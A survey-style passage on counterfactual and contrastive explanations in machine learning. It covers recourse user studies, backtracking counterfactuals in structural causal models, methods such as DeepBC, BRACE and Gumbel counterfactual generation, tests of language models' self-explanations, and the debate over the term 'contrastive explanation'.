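Recourse researchers care about what people do after reading an explanation. In *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (2025), Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos had participants act as career counsellors for students whose internship applications had been rejected. Participants read the rejection letter and chose courses for the student to take before reapplying. The goal was to get the student accepted in as few semesters as possible.

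Some letters contained a counterfactual explanation, and others listed the features that had counted most. The program that wrote the explanations had no information about when the college offered each course, so the recommended courses sometimes took longer than others that would also have been enough.

Both kinds of letter led to about the same acceptance rate. But when the recommended courses fitted the timetable badly, students whose counsellors had read counterfactual explanations were accepted later. Most of these counsellors said they had concentrated on getting the student accepted, while those with the simple lists more often considered speed as well. Offering two counterfactual explanations instead of one raised the acceptance rate but did not remove the delay. Even so, participants liked the simple lists least in every experiment.

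This is closer to a refused applicant's situation than Tom's salary is, and it shows a drawback of treating an explanation as instructions. But the recommended courses did work, so the counsellors were not wrong about causes. They overlooked alternatives that the program had no way to identify as better.

People also draw wrong conclusions about the program from explanations. For *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) interviewed nine people about an AI system that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. All nine understood that they would have to make the suggested changes together. But seven thought the features in the smallest set of changes must have been the most important for the original score. This does not follow, because a feature can appear in that set when a small change to it is enough to cross the threshold, even if another feature contributed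 much more to the score.

Showing the participants other kinds of explanation did not reliably correct this. One participant still thought the changed features were the important ones after reading an explanation that measured importance. Xuan and colleagues then built a chatbot that tells people why an explanation can't answer their question, then offers one that can. In a test with 316 people, the chatbot made them better at recognising unsupported conclusions. That test used importance scores and graphs of how the prediction varies with one feature, so we don't know how well the chatbot would work for counterfactual explanations.

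An earlier study of 200 people by Xuan, Small and colleagues, *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, found that people understood importance scores better than counterfactual explanations but were also more likely to read too much into the scores. People who did so tended to be overconfident.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes accompanying counterfactual explanations with an "explanation card". It argues that a refused applicant will use the explanation to work out how to get the loan, and may assume that the advice will still hold if other features change in the meantime. That assumption can be false for a complex model. The card is more specific than a general warning about correlation because it addresses the conclusion the applicant is likely to draw.

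### Would another name make a difference?

None of these experiments varied what the explanations were called. Tešić and Hahn's participants read each sentence under the label "Explanation", so any effect the sentences had did not depend on the word "counterfactual". Winikoff's comparison of full and contrastive answers varied their content but not their name.

A study of the name would have to keep the explanation the same. For example, all participants could read that the bank's program would have approved an income of £45,000, under the heading "Counterfactual explanation", "Contrastive explanation" or simply "Explanation". They would then answer three questions:

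1. If the bank changed only the income in the record to £45,000, what would the program decide?
2. If the applicant took a job that paid £45,000, would the program approve their next application?
3. Would the new job make the applicant more likely to repay?

People can answer only the first question from the explanation. A good name would help them answer it correctly without making them more confident about the other two. The third question matters because an action can change the prediction without improving the outcome, as with cough medicine at the hospital door. If the researchers generated the applicants from known equations, they could also check whether people's answers were correct, which Tešić and Hahn could not do.

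The study should include researchers, software developers and regulators as well as bank customers. Customers may never see the technical name, but specialists see it in papers and may already know "counterfactual" from causal statistics. The specialists could read a description of a method under one name or the other, then say whether the method needs a causal model and whether its results are safe to use as advice.

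The effect of a name is likely to be small, so the study would need many participants, about 390 in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a fifth of a standard deviation between two groups. It would also be worth including a group that sees the existing name with a one-sentence warning, since a bank could add a warning immediately, without waiting for the field to adopt a new name.

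## Backtracking counterfactuals

"If your income had been £45,000" doesn't specify how the higher income would have come about. In a deterministic model, the causal equations and the background terms together fix the value of every variable, so a variable can have a different value only if we change an equation or the background terms. An intervention changes an equation, whereas a backtracking counterfactual keeps all the equations and changes the background terms.

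In *Backtracking Counterfactuals*, von Kügelgen and colleagues use Pearl's example of a firing squad to show how much the two answers can differ. A court orders an execution, the captain signals, two riflemen shoot and the prisoner dies. The captain signals exactly when the court gives the order, and both riflemen shoot exactly when he signals. What would have happened if the first rifleman had not shot? If we intervene on him, perhaps by imagining that his rifle jammed, the second rifleman still shoots and the prisoner still dies. If we backtrack, the first rifleman could have held his fire only because the court never gave the order, so the second rifleman doesn't shoot either and the prisoner lives.

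Lewis and Pearl both allow the laws to be broken, Lewis by a small miracle and Pearl by replacing an equation. More recently, philosophers such as Cian Dorr and Barry Loewer have argued for changing the starting conditions instead. Woodward thinks backtracking and interventional counterfactuals are both legitimate. We can use backtracking to work out how the past would have had to differ for the present to be different, and interventions to work out whether one thing causes another. Von Kügelgen and colleagues agree that both are legitimate, and they gave the first general definition of backtracking for structural causal models.

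### Had Y been 3

Their main example is the model of schooling (X), salary (Y) and savings (Z), in which X := U_X, Y := X + U_Y and Z := X + Y + U_Z. We observed X = 1, Y = 2 and Z = 2, so the background terms were 1, 1 and −1. Setting Y to 3 by intervention gave Z = 3. Suppose instead that we had observed a Y of 3 with all the equations intact. Then

X + U_Y = 3.

The actual values add up to only 2, so at least one of them has to be higher. If U_Z stays at −1, then Z = X + 3 − 1 = X + 2, and the answer depends on how much of the difference we put down to schooling:

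| Where the difference comes from | X | U_Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better pay for the same schooling | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| More schooling | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Half from each | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The first row has the same values as the intervention, but every equation still holds. In *A New Approach to Backtracking Counterfactual Explanations*, Fatemi, Sharifian and Yassaee (2025) prove that one of the backtracking answers matches the interventional one whenever every combination of values corresponds to exactly one set of background terms. The firing squad does not meet this condition, because the riflemen have no background terms of their own.

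There are infinitely many other rows, so we need a rule for which background terms are closest to the actual ones. If we add up the squares of the changes, putting the whole increase of 1 into one term gives 1, while splitting it equally gives 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. The equal split is therefore closest, and Z is 3.5. If we add up the absolute changes, every split has a total of 1, so they all tie. If we count how many terms change, the first two rows tie and the third is farther away.

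### The backtracking conditional

Von Kügelgen and colleagues express closeness as a probability distribution, P_B(U\* | U), which they call the backtracking conditional. U stands for the actual background terms and U\* for those of the imagined world. For every possible U, the distribution states how likely each U\* is before we take any observations into account. They then compute the answer in three steps:

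1. Cross-world abduction: consider pairs of worlds, one actual and one imagined. Keep only the pairs in which the actual world fits what we observed and the imagined world fits the "if" clause.
2. Marginalisation: add up the probabilities over the actual background terms, which leaves a distribution over the imagined ones.
3. Prediction: run the unchanged equations on the imagined background terms.

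In the example, they let each imagined term follow a bell curve centred on its actual value, with variances σ_X², σ_Y² and σ_Z². A larger variance means that we more readily imagine that term being different. The first step fixes the actual terms at 1, 1 and −1 and requires the imagined U_X and U_Y to add up to 3. The average answer is then

Z = 3 + σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_Y²).

With equal variances, the average is 3.5. It approaches 3 if we think schooling could hardly have been different, and 4 if we think the same of U_Y. Individual answers vary around this average because the rule allows many imagined worlds.

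At one extreme, we could ignore what actually happened and draw the imagined terms from the whole population. X would then average 1.5 and Z would average 4.5, as we would expect for a stranger if we knew only that their salary was 3. Only the closeness rule makes the answer specific to this person.

Some questions have no backtracking answer. The equations of the firing squad rule out a world in which one rifleman shoots and the other doesn't, so we can't ask what would have happened in that world without breaking one of them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues sketch a combined model for such cases, in which each equation has a switch that can override it.

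### When people backtrack

People reason in both ways, according to the psychological research that von Kügelgen and colleagues review. Gerstenberg and colleagues found in 2013 that people were more likely to backtrack when the question directed them to the causes of the imagined event, and that most did not backtrack when the question was about its effects. Rips and Edwards found in the same year that people try to infer how the imagined event would most likely have come about, and that context and exact wording affect what they infer. Han and colleagues suggested in 2014 that people prefer to backtrack only if doing so makes the statement true.

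Lucas and Kemp (2015) modelled this behaviour with a single number, s, which represents how stable people think the background is. Each background term keeps its actual value with probability s and otherwise takes a fresh random value. When s is 1, nothing in the background changes, and when s is 0, the imagined world has no connection with the actual one.

Historians seem to backtrack too. The philosopher Julian Reiss argues that when they ask how an event could have gone differently, they look for a change in earlier circumstances that was likely at the time, instead of imagining a miracle.

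The wording of an explanation might therefore affect what people conclude from it. "If Tom rented a penthouse, he would earn more" sounds plausible if we backtrack, because he would need a higher salary to afford the rent, but it is false if we imagine only moving him into one. The bank's sentence about £45,000 doesn't indicate whether the applicant should think about causes or effects, so one applicant might imagine a sudden raise and another a different career.

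### Three models with the same answers

Backtracking counterfactuals cannot reveal which variable causes which. Von Kügelgen and colleagues show this with three models of two variables and one background term. Suppose we observe X = 1 and Y = 1, and ask what Y would have been had X been 0:

| Equations | Backtracking | Intervention do(X := 0) |
|---|---|---|
| X := U, Y := X | Y = 0 | Y = 0 |
| Y := U, X := Y | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
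| X := U, Y := U | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |

X causes Y in the first model, Y causes X in the second, and U causes both in the third. In all three, X and Y always equal U, so if X had been 0, U and Y would also have been 0. More generally, two models give the same backtracking answers whenever the same background terms lead to the same values of all the variables in both, even if their equations differ.

This makes backtracking less demanding, because we need to know only how the background terms determine the variables overall. To work out the effect of an intervention, we need each separate equation. But it also makes backtracking useless for predicting what an action will do. In the hospital example, where infection causes coughing, "If this visitor had not been coughing, they would not have been infected" is true if we backtrack, but suppressing the cough would not cure them.

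Backtracking can also make something look like a cause when it isn't. *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) considers a standard example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock shatters it before Billy's can hit it. Suppose we decide that the closest world in which Billy doesn't throw is one in which neither throws. The bottle then survives, and Billy's throw counts as a cause of its shattering.

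Even the smaller amount of knowledge that backtracking requires may be unavailable. For example, the budgeting course produces the same data in worlds A and B but would help the applicant only in world A. Nothing in the model causes people to take the course, so we can imagine the applicant taking it without changing any other background term. Backtracking therefore gives a score of 1.5 in world A and 0.5 in world B, just as intervention does. De Aguas and Jullum (2026), in *Scope-Restricted Backtracking Counterfactuals*, add that data don't generally determine the closeness rule either. Whoever chooses it should report how the answers change under other choices.

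### Two complaints about the 2017 method

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell's method changes some features and keeps the rest at their actual values, so it doesn't backtrack to the causes of the changed features or account for the effects of changing them. Von Kügelgen and colleagues point out that critics have faulted it for each of these omissions.

In *Causal Explanations and XAI* (2022), Beckers, who co-wrote the backtracking paper, wants explanations that guide action and therefore describe interventions. In the loan example, this favours the raise to $85,000, which accounts for its effect on savings. But Beckers does not think that figure is a sufficient explanation by itself, because an applicant who hears it might spend some of the savings and be refused again.

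Beckers therefore adds two lists to an explanation. The first contains the features that must stay at their actual values, and the second contains those that nobody should interfere with. For this applicant, the original $2,500 deposit must stay the same, and their deposit and salary must still determine their savings. The 2017 method is the special case in which every other feature must stay at its actual value. Beckers proves that the distinctions make no difference if no feature affects any other.

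Mahajan, Tan and Sharma (2019) and Crupi and colleagues (2022) instead criticize the method for ignoring violations of causal laws, such as a higher salary with no extra savings. Mahajan and colleagues penalize records that violate these laws during the search. Von Kügelgen and colleagues read both proposals as a kind of backtracking, although neither group describes its proposal that way.

Their own suggestion is to say that "x rather than x\*" explains why the model predicted y rather than y\* if x\* is the most likely input, given the actual case and the imagined prediction:

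x\* maximises P_B(x\* | y\*, x, y).

Limiting how many features can differ would keep explanations short. Requiring all the other features to stay as they were can also recover a version of the 2017 method.

We can apply this to the same loan applicant, who has a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $25,000. Approval requires salary + 5 × balance to reach $225,000, and balance := 0.3 × salary + U, where U is the balance's background term. Suppose we penalise squared changes in the background terms, and the one for salary could easily vary by twice as much as U. The closest approved case has $5,000 more salary and $2,500 more in U. The extra salary adds another $1,500 to the balance, so the explanation is a salary of $80,000 and a balance of $29,000. People like this applicant who get the loan most likely earn slightly more and are somewhat thriftier.

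This diagnoses the refusal, but the applicant can't use it to work out what a raise alone would do. Von Kügelgen and colleagues accept that giving advice requires interventions, and they recommend backtracking for people who want to understand, diagnose or contest a decision.

The case for using backtracking counterfactuals is strong for diagnosis but mixed for contesting a decision. Under Rule 1, the lending rule that looks only at income, explanations from the 2017 method never include an applicant's group. For the applicant who earns 45 in group 0, a backtracking explanation might be that approval would most likely have come about if they had belonged to group 1 and earned 55. This would expose a disadvantage that the bank passes on. However, a bank that chose its own closeness rule could hide the disadvantage, like the dishonest bank in Baron's example, by treating a change of group as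 very unlikely.

Backtracking can also mislead us about which features a program uses. Beckers describes customers who take out a safety deposit box once their savings exceed $1,000,000. If we backtrack, we conclude that a refused applicant would have been rich enough to get the loan if they had had such a box, even if the bank's program does not use boxes as an input. To find out whether the program uses a feature, it is better to change that feature alone, as in a flip test.

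### Thicker digits and an imaginary beard

The three-step computation is too slow for data such as photographs. *Deep Backtracking Counterfactuals for Causally Compliant Explanations* (Kladny, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2023) makes it practical by training neural networks to serve as the causal equations. The method, DeepBC, works out the background terms of the actual case, then searches for the terms closest to these that make the "if" clause true and runs them through the unchanged networks. A second version draws a variety of likely answers instead of only the closest one.

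They tested it on images of handwritten digits in which thicker strokes tend to be brighter, because thickness affects brightness in the equations that generated the data. When they asked what a digit would have looked like had it been brighter, DeepBC made it both brighter and thicker. An intervention made it brighter without changing its thickness, producing a thin, bright digit unlike those in the data. When they asked about thickness instead, the two methods agreed, since nothing else in the model affects thickness.

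Kladny and colleagues also trained a model with the arrow between thickness and brightness reversed, and its answers were wrong. This is consistent with the earlier result that backtracking cannot tell causal structures apart, because that result applies to models in which the same background terms lead to the same values. Two models trained on the same images with different arrows generally don't meet that condition, so DeepBC still needs the right causal graph.

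A second test used photographs of celebrities with labels for age, gender, beard and baldness. Kladny and colleagues asked what would have been different if an elderly woman had a beard, and allowed only a few changes. DeepBC changed her gender and kept her age. It also made her balder, because old men are often bald in the data. A method that ignored the causal graph also changed her gender but didn't make her balder.

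This question is about the woman, not about a program's label for her photograph. Kladny and colleagues see this as an advantage because DeepBC can deal with the real variables, not only a model's predictions. For a loan, it could show how an applicant who repays would have differed from one who defaults. A refused applicant may be more interested in what would have led the bank's program to approve them. We can use DeepBC for that question too by including the program as one of the equations. With a single input variable, its search then becomes the 2017 search, except that it measures distance between background terms.

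DeepBC assumes that the causal graph is known, that no hidden factor affects more than one variable, and that the observed values determine all the background terms. The last assumption fails for an equation as simple as X := U², because X = 4 could come from U = 2 or U = −2.

### Two distances at once

Fatemi and colleagues think that DeepBC can stray too far from the person's actual record, because it considers only the distance between background terms. Their method, BRACE, adds the two distances together:

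min over x′:  d(x, x′) + λ × d(u, u′),  subject to h(x′) = the desired prediction,

where u and u′ are the background terms behind the records x and x′. If λ is 0, this is the 2017 method, and as λ grows it approaches DeepBC. BRACE is also a case of von Kügelgen and colleagues' definition, with a closeness rule that takes both distances into account.

They tried it on the German credit records that Karimi and colleagues had used, with a logistic regression as the classifier. One applicant was a 24-year-old woman whom the model classed as high-risk. Gender stayed fixed, and the methods gave these records for a low-risk prediction (the monthly payment is the loan divided by the number of months):

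| Method | Age | Loan | Months | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual record | 24 | $4,308 | 48 | $90 |
| 2017 method | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| Minimal intervention | 24 | $4,308 | 32.8 | $131 |
| BRACE, λ = 1 | 24 | $4,087 | 33.0 | $124 |
| BRACE, λ = 1.2 | 24 | $3,736 | 33.3 | $112 |
| DeepBC | 27.2 | $2,727 | 35.7 | $76 |

The 2017 method and the minimal intervention agree because the repayment period affects no other feature in the model. Fatemi and colleagues argue that BRACE gives more useful advice than either, since a payment close to the original $90 is easier for the applicant to manage. But by that standard DeepBC does best, with a payment 15% away from the original, compared with 25% for the better BRACE result. DeepBC also does best for the only other applicant they report, a man who wanted to borrow $14,027. But it changes the applicants' ages as well, so the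 woman would have to wait three years.

Fatemi and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, BRACE can find a record at least as close to the original as causal recourse can. But they judge an intervention by how much it changes the whole record, including side effects such as the extra savings that follow a raise. So the theorem doesn't show that BRACE's advice takes less effort, and neither does the experiment, which covered two applicants and didn't test the advice on people.

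### Which background terms may change

Full backtracking allows every background term to change, including irrelevant ones. In the example with Y = 3, letting U_Z change only makes the answer for Z less certain, because savings have no effect on salary. De Aguas and Jullum have the user choose a "scope", the set of terms that can change. If only U_Y can change, Z is 3, and if only U_X can, Z is 4. If both can, Z again depends on the closeness rule, but without the extra uncertainty from U_Z. If only U_Z can change, the question has no answer, because Y stays at 2.

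They applied this to the Adult census records with a classifier that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. For 200 people with unfavourable predictions, they first allowed only the background term for education to change, and drew its new value without regard to the old one. Among the imagined cases with a favourable prediction, education was higher in 99.6% on average. Working hours and occupation could still change, because both depend on education in the model. Hours were longer in 76.6% of these cases and occupation was different in 63.3%.

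The prediction became favourable in only 7.6% of the imagined cases, and in 8.9% when every background term could change. When de Aguas and Jullum required the new background terms to stay close to the old ones, these figures fell to 3.2% and 5.1%. They also work out when such an explanation is equivalent to a policy of changing certain features directly. Even then, they call it recourse only if people can change those features and the changes are effective.

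*Transporting the Past* (Liu, Fatemi and Sra, 2026) deals with equations such as X := U², where the observation is consistent with several values of the background term U. The method keeps all these values and moves each to the nearest value that makes the "if" clause true. Had X been 9 instead of 4, for example, a U of 2 would move to 3 and a U of −2 to −3. A stricter version also requires the background terms to remain independent of one another. In one of the paper's examples, this reduces two equally likely answers to one.

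Liu and colleagues tested the method only on simulated models, and they expect it to become very slow with many variables. In three of these models, the unchanged equations could have produced 100%, 88% and 0% of the outcomes that interventions led to, so the choice between breaking a law and changing the starting conditions can matter a lot.

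## Counterfactual texts for explaining language models

The same ambiguity arises when the input is a text rather than a row of numbers. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, give the made-up restaurant review "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter." Suppose a program that predicts star ratings gives this review four stars, but only two if we replace "Excellent" with "Terrible". The edited review is a counterfactual explanation of the four-star rating.

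By contrast, a structural counterfactual is what this diner would have written if the lobster really had been terrible. The diner's tastes and writing habits stay fixed, but anything the lobster affects can change. The diner might have sent the lobster back and argued with the waiter, or been too annoyed to mention the decor.

| | Review |
|---|---|
| What the diner wrote | Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter. |
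| The same review with the food edited | Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter. |
| What the diner might have written after a bad meal | Terrible lobster. We sent it back and the waiter argued with us. |

The program might give the third review one star. If we backtrack, the review could be different again, because a terrible lobster suggests a worse restaurant, perhaps one with shabbier decor.

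### Reviews rewritten by other people

CEBaB is a set of restaurant reviews for testing methods that explain a program's predictions. Abraham and colleagues took 2,299 real reviews from the booking website OpenTable and paid people online to rewrite them so that one aspect (food, service, ambiance or noise) became positive, negative or unmentioned, while everything else stayed the same. This produced 15,089 texts, including the originals. Five people then rated each text, and in 99% of cases most of them agreed that the aspect had changed as intended.

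We measure an aspect's effect on a program's prediction by subtracting the program's output for the original review from its output for the rewritten one. An explanation method has to estimate this difference without access to the rewritten review, and its error is the distance between its estimate and the measured difference.

Abraham and colleagues compared several methods with a simple baseline. To estimate the effect of bad food on the lobster review, the baseline finds another real review with bad food, good decor and bad service, and uses the program's output for that review. No method clearly beat the baseline, and most did worse.

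Their formal definition describes a structural counterfactual, since it changes one aspect of the diner's situation and holds the rest fixed. But the people who rewrote the reviews had not eaten the meals, and their instructions ruled out knock-on changes like those in the third review above. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (2022) therefore calls the rewritten reviews "approximate counterfactuals". The rewrites are reliable evidence of how a program responds to edits, but weaker evidence of how it would have responded to what the diner would have written if that aspect had been different.

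### Invented job applicants

In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem by inventing the writers. They use a structural causal model to generate interviews with nurses about their risk of violence at work, posts describing symptoms, and personal statements by job applicants. In the model for job applicants, gender affects education and work experience, which affect how well qualified the applicant is.

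The language model GPT-4o writes each statement from the applicant's characteristics, a persona (such as motives and skills) and a template based on the structure of a real statement. It always picks its highest-scoring next word, so this step adds no randomness. To change an applicant's gender, Toker and colleagues keep the persona, the template and all the other background terms, recalculate education and experience, and have GPT-4o write the statement again. The new statement is a true structural counterfactual, but the applicant is fictional.

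One of the methods they tested asks a language model to edit the original text. In earlier research, this had worked better on CEBaB than looking for similar texts. On the new data, it had an average error of 0.55, compared with 0.34 for the best method, which looks for similar texts using a model trained on the same task. When the methods were used to predict which of two changes would affect a prediction more, the editing method was right 49% of the time, about as good as guessing, while the best method was right 74% of the time.

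Toker and colleagues think edits did well on CEBaB because people had also produced the correct answers by editing. If so, CEBaB partly tested how well a language model imitates human editors. This explanation seems plausible, though the invented equations also put the editing method at a disadvantage, because a language model cannot infer them from one statement.

They also found that GPT-4o, when it judged the applicants, responded less to gender than the equations implied (0.208 compared with 0.369 on their scale). They suggest that its developers trained it to be less sensitive to such characteristics. But in these equations gender matters only through things like education and experience, so even a program that ignored gender would respond to a change of gender. GPT-4o may simply give education and experience less weight than the equations do.

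### Replaying a language model's luck

When a language model itself produces the text, we know much more about how the text came about. The model gives every possible next token (a word or part of a word) a score, ℓ, and then picks one at random, with higher-scoring tokens more likely. It adds the chosen token to the text and repeats the process. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, turn this into a structural causal model by separating the scores from the luck:

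next token := the token w with the highest ℓ(w) + U(w).

Each U(w) is an independent random number drawn from the Gumbel distribution, which has a lopsided, bell-like curve. With this distribution, each token has exactly the same probability of being chosen as under the usual method. The U terms are the background terms, and fixing them determines the text.

Suppose a model has to complete "The Louvre is in", and the only candidates are Paris, with a score of 2, and Rome, with a score of 0. Someone then edits the model to "believe" that the museum is in Rome, which changes the scores to 1 and 2. If the luck was 0.5 for Paris and 1.0 for Rome, replaying it gives:

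| | Paris | Rome | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | 0 + 1.0 = 1.0 | Paris |
| Edited model, same luck | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 2 + 1.0 = 3.0 | Rome |

If the luck had been 1.9 for Paris and 0.2 for Rome, the edited model would still have chosen Paris, by 2.9 to 2.2.

Usually we have only the finished text and must infer the luck from it. This is the abduction step, and the method carries it out separately for each token in the text:

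1. Draw a winning total for the token that appeared, from a Gumbel curve whose position depends on all the scores.
2. Draw a total for every other token from its own curve, cut off at the winning total so that it loses.
3. Subtract each token's score from its total. What remains is its luck.

The method then regenerates the text with the edited model, using the same random values. If the new text is longer than the original, the method samples new random values for the rest.

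### A pope founds the Louvre

Ravfogel and colleagues used this to look for side effects of several ways of changing a model. One, called MEMIT, rewrites a single fact in the model's weights. They used it to change the Louvre's location to Rome in one copy of the model and the koala's habitat to New Zealand in another. They also tried steering, which shifts a model's internal calculations in a chosen direction while it runs, and instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

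For each change, they had the original model continue 500 sentences from Wikipedia, nearly all unrelated to the change, and then generated counterfactual versions of the continuations. A perfectly targeted change would have left the unrelated continuations as they were. MEMIT came closest, but its texts still differed from the originals by 10–15%. In one example, the koala edit changed a moth's location from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy. Steering meant to make biographies of male professors resemble those of women turned one professor of education in Chicago into a professor of microbiology in San Francisco.

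These percentages can make a small side effect look large. The model generates each token based on the ones before it, so changing one early token can alter the rest of the sentence.

They also took 75 texts that placed the Louvre in Paris. With the edited model, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome and the rest still mentioned Paris. Other details changed too; for example, a sentence saying that Bernard le Gendre established the museum in Paris in 1308 now said that Pope Hadrian established it in Rome in 1108.

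Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes against the edit, because they wanted it to change only the location. But if the Louvre had been in Rome, someone else would probably have founded it. Naming the pope as founder is therefore a reasonable guess if we wanted to know what would have been different in that world, though it is a side effect if we wanted a minimal edit. The moth's move to Switzerland is a fault either way.

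### Should we hold the luck fixed?

Other ways of drawing tokens at random give the same probabilities as the Gumbel curve but different counterfactuals, just as worlds A and B in the budgeting example gave the same data but led to different advice. Ravfogel and colleagues prefer the Gumbel version partly because it is stable, meaning the token changes only if the edit raises the new token's probability relative to the old one's.

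Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, objects to holding the luck fixed at all. If a model answers "Blue" when we ask for its favourite color, we can find out what it might have answered to a question about food by asking that question now. Beckers thinks we should treat the model's choices as truly random, in which case we can't learn anything from the luck behind "Blue" about its answer to a different prompt.

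*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) points out that replaying the luck that produced a token always makes that token more likely to appear again. In the Louvre example, the edited model would choose Paris 27% of the time with fresh luck, but 31% with luck that had produced Paris before. Beckers considers this a drawback for counterfactual explanations, because they look for small changes to the input that make a large difference to the output.

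Rerunning a model seems the better way to explain how it responds to prompts, and it is the only method available to people who can't see the model's scores. But Beckers's argument covers only changes to the prompt, and Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model. For their purpose, holding the randomness fixed has a clear advantage, because it reproduces the original text exactly when there is no edit, so any difference must come from the edit. Two fresh runs would differ even without one.

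Neither method shows what a human writer would have written. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) comes closer. It uses a language model in place of the student, infers the randomness that would have made the model write the student's text, and reuses it to generate a version that would have earned a different mark. But that randomness may have little to do with how the student wrote the text.

### Testing a model's stated reasons

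People can also ask a language model to explain its own answers. Researchers test these explanations by editing the input and running the model again. This measures how the model's answer would differ if the input were different, which is the kind of counterfactual that a counterfactual explanation describes.

The most direct test is to ask the model for an edit that would reverse its answer. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) does this and tries each edit in a new conversation, so that the original text can't influence the result. It concludes that such explanations are unreliable.

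*Walk the Talk?* (2025) tests ordinary explanations instead. A second language model rewrites the question to change one concept at a time. The researchers then compare how much each concept affects the tested model's answers with how often its explanations mention that concept as a reason. This method again measures responses to edited questions and uses no causal model of the people in them.

Other tests measure whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's next answer. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), the predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed question about the same passage. The predictor then predicts the model's new answer, first without the explanation and then with it. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses a similar two-stage test with both people and language models as predictors. The counterfactual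 here is the model's actual answer to the changed question, whether or not it differs from the original answer.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, look for surprising behaviour in ordinary use. In one case, the model Gemma-3-27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). Despite the names of its inputs, randomNum(10, 2) returns whole numbers from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9 in 26 of 30 attempts. When an AI investigator renamed the inputs "a" and "b", Gemma made this mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts, so the names had caused the mistake.

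This experiment compares error rates over many runs without holding the randomness in each run fixed, so it shows the average effect of the names, not what would have happened in a particular run. That hardly matters here because, if the two rates are accurate, at most one in 26 of the wrong answers would still have been wrong with the new names. But if an edit had lowered the error rate only from 50% to 40%, the share of wrong answers that stayed wrong could be anything from none to 80%.

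Karvonen and colleagues then trained models to predict whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The models improved, including on kinds of prompts they had not seen in training. However, a different model trained on the same examples predicted their behaviour just as well, so there was no sign that a model has special access to its own workings. They also trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words. On new cases, these explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the models often named specific edits that would not have changed their behaviour.

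### Why this word and not that one

Some researchers explain a language model's choice of word without editing the text. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) draws on Lipton's work to explain why a model chose one token rather than another, called the foil. Without a foil, standard methods usually attribute the choice mostly to the preceding word, which is seldom informative.

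*Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) calculates how much each earlier word added to the score of the chosen token and how much it added to the foil's score, then subtracts the second from the first. Suppose a model continues "The noisy dogs" with "bark", and the contributions are as follows:

| Earlier word | "bark" | "barks" | "sleep" | "bark" rather than "barks" | "bark" rather than "sleep" |
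|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| noisy | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| dogs | 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

The model predicted "bark" rather than "barks" because of the plural "dogs", and "bark" rather than "sleep" because of "noisy". Anything that supports both candidates equally cancels out, much as Miller's comparison of a bee with a fly left out the features they share.

The explanation depends on the foil, so someone has to choose a sensible one. To study models' mistakes, *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) looks through the model's ten highest-scoring tokens at the point where it went wrong and takes the first that would plausibly have led to a better answer. If there is none, the researchers consult a stronger model, and if that fails, they pick a token by hand.

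These explanations are contrastive but not counterfactual, because they divide up the scores for the actual text and contain no altered input. We also can't be sure from them what an edit would do. If we deleted "noisy", the model might still choose "bark", since "dogs" may contribute differently in a shorter sentence. To find out, we would have to run the model on the edited text.

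## The arguments for and against the name contrastive explanation

Some researchers say "contrastive explanation" for what Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell called a counterfactual explanation, although the two words can't be synonyms if an explanation can be contrastive without being counterfactual. The main example of this usage is the recourse survey by Karimi and colleagues, which *ACM Computing Surveys* published in December 2022 with the subtitle "Contrastive Explanations and Consequential Recommendations". Their earlier preprint had the same title.

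### Three words and two questions

In the survey's example, a bank refuses a mortgage to a 28-year-old software engineer. She wants to know why, and what she can do to get the loan in future. Karimi and colleagues rewrite her questions as follows:

1. What profile would have led to receiving the loan?
2. What actions would have led her to develop this profile?

They call an answer about the profile a contrastive explanation and an answer about actions a consequential recommendation. "Counterfactual" covers both, because each answer supposes a change to something that led up to the refusal. They therefore also accept the names "counterfactual explanation" and "counterfactual recommendation".

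A contrastive explanation requires knowledge only of the last step before the refusal, in which the program turned the engineer's inputs into a prediction. A recommendation also requires knowledge of how those inputs came about, for example how a raise affects savings. An action that works always leads to a record that the program approves, so anyone who finds a recommendation also has a contrastive explanation. The reverse is not true, because the engineer can know which record would be approved without knowing how to reach it.

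This distinction is useful, but it doesn't depend on the new name. Karimi and colleagues also still use the old one. They note that the nearest contrastive explanations are "a.k.a. counterfactual explanations". Their formulas write the altered record as x^CF, with CF for "counterfactual", and they call the record that results from an action a "structural counterfactual". Someone who only wants to separate explanations from advice could adopt "consequential recommendation" and keep "counterfactual explanation".

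### Avoiding a causal misreading

Other researchers changed the name to prevent confusion. In *REASONX*, State, Ruggieri and Turini (2026) present a tool that explains the predictions of decision trees. They say in a footnote that they depart from other work in explainable AI by using "contrastive explanation", because these explanations are close to, but not the same as, the counterfactuals of causal statistics.

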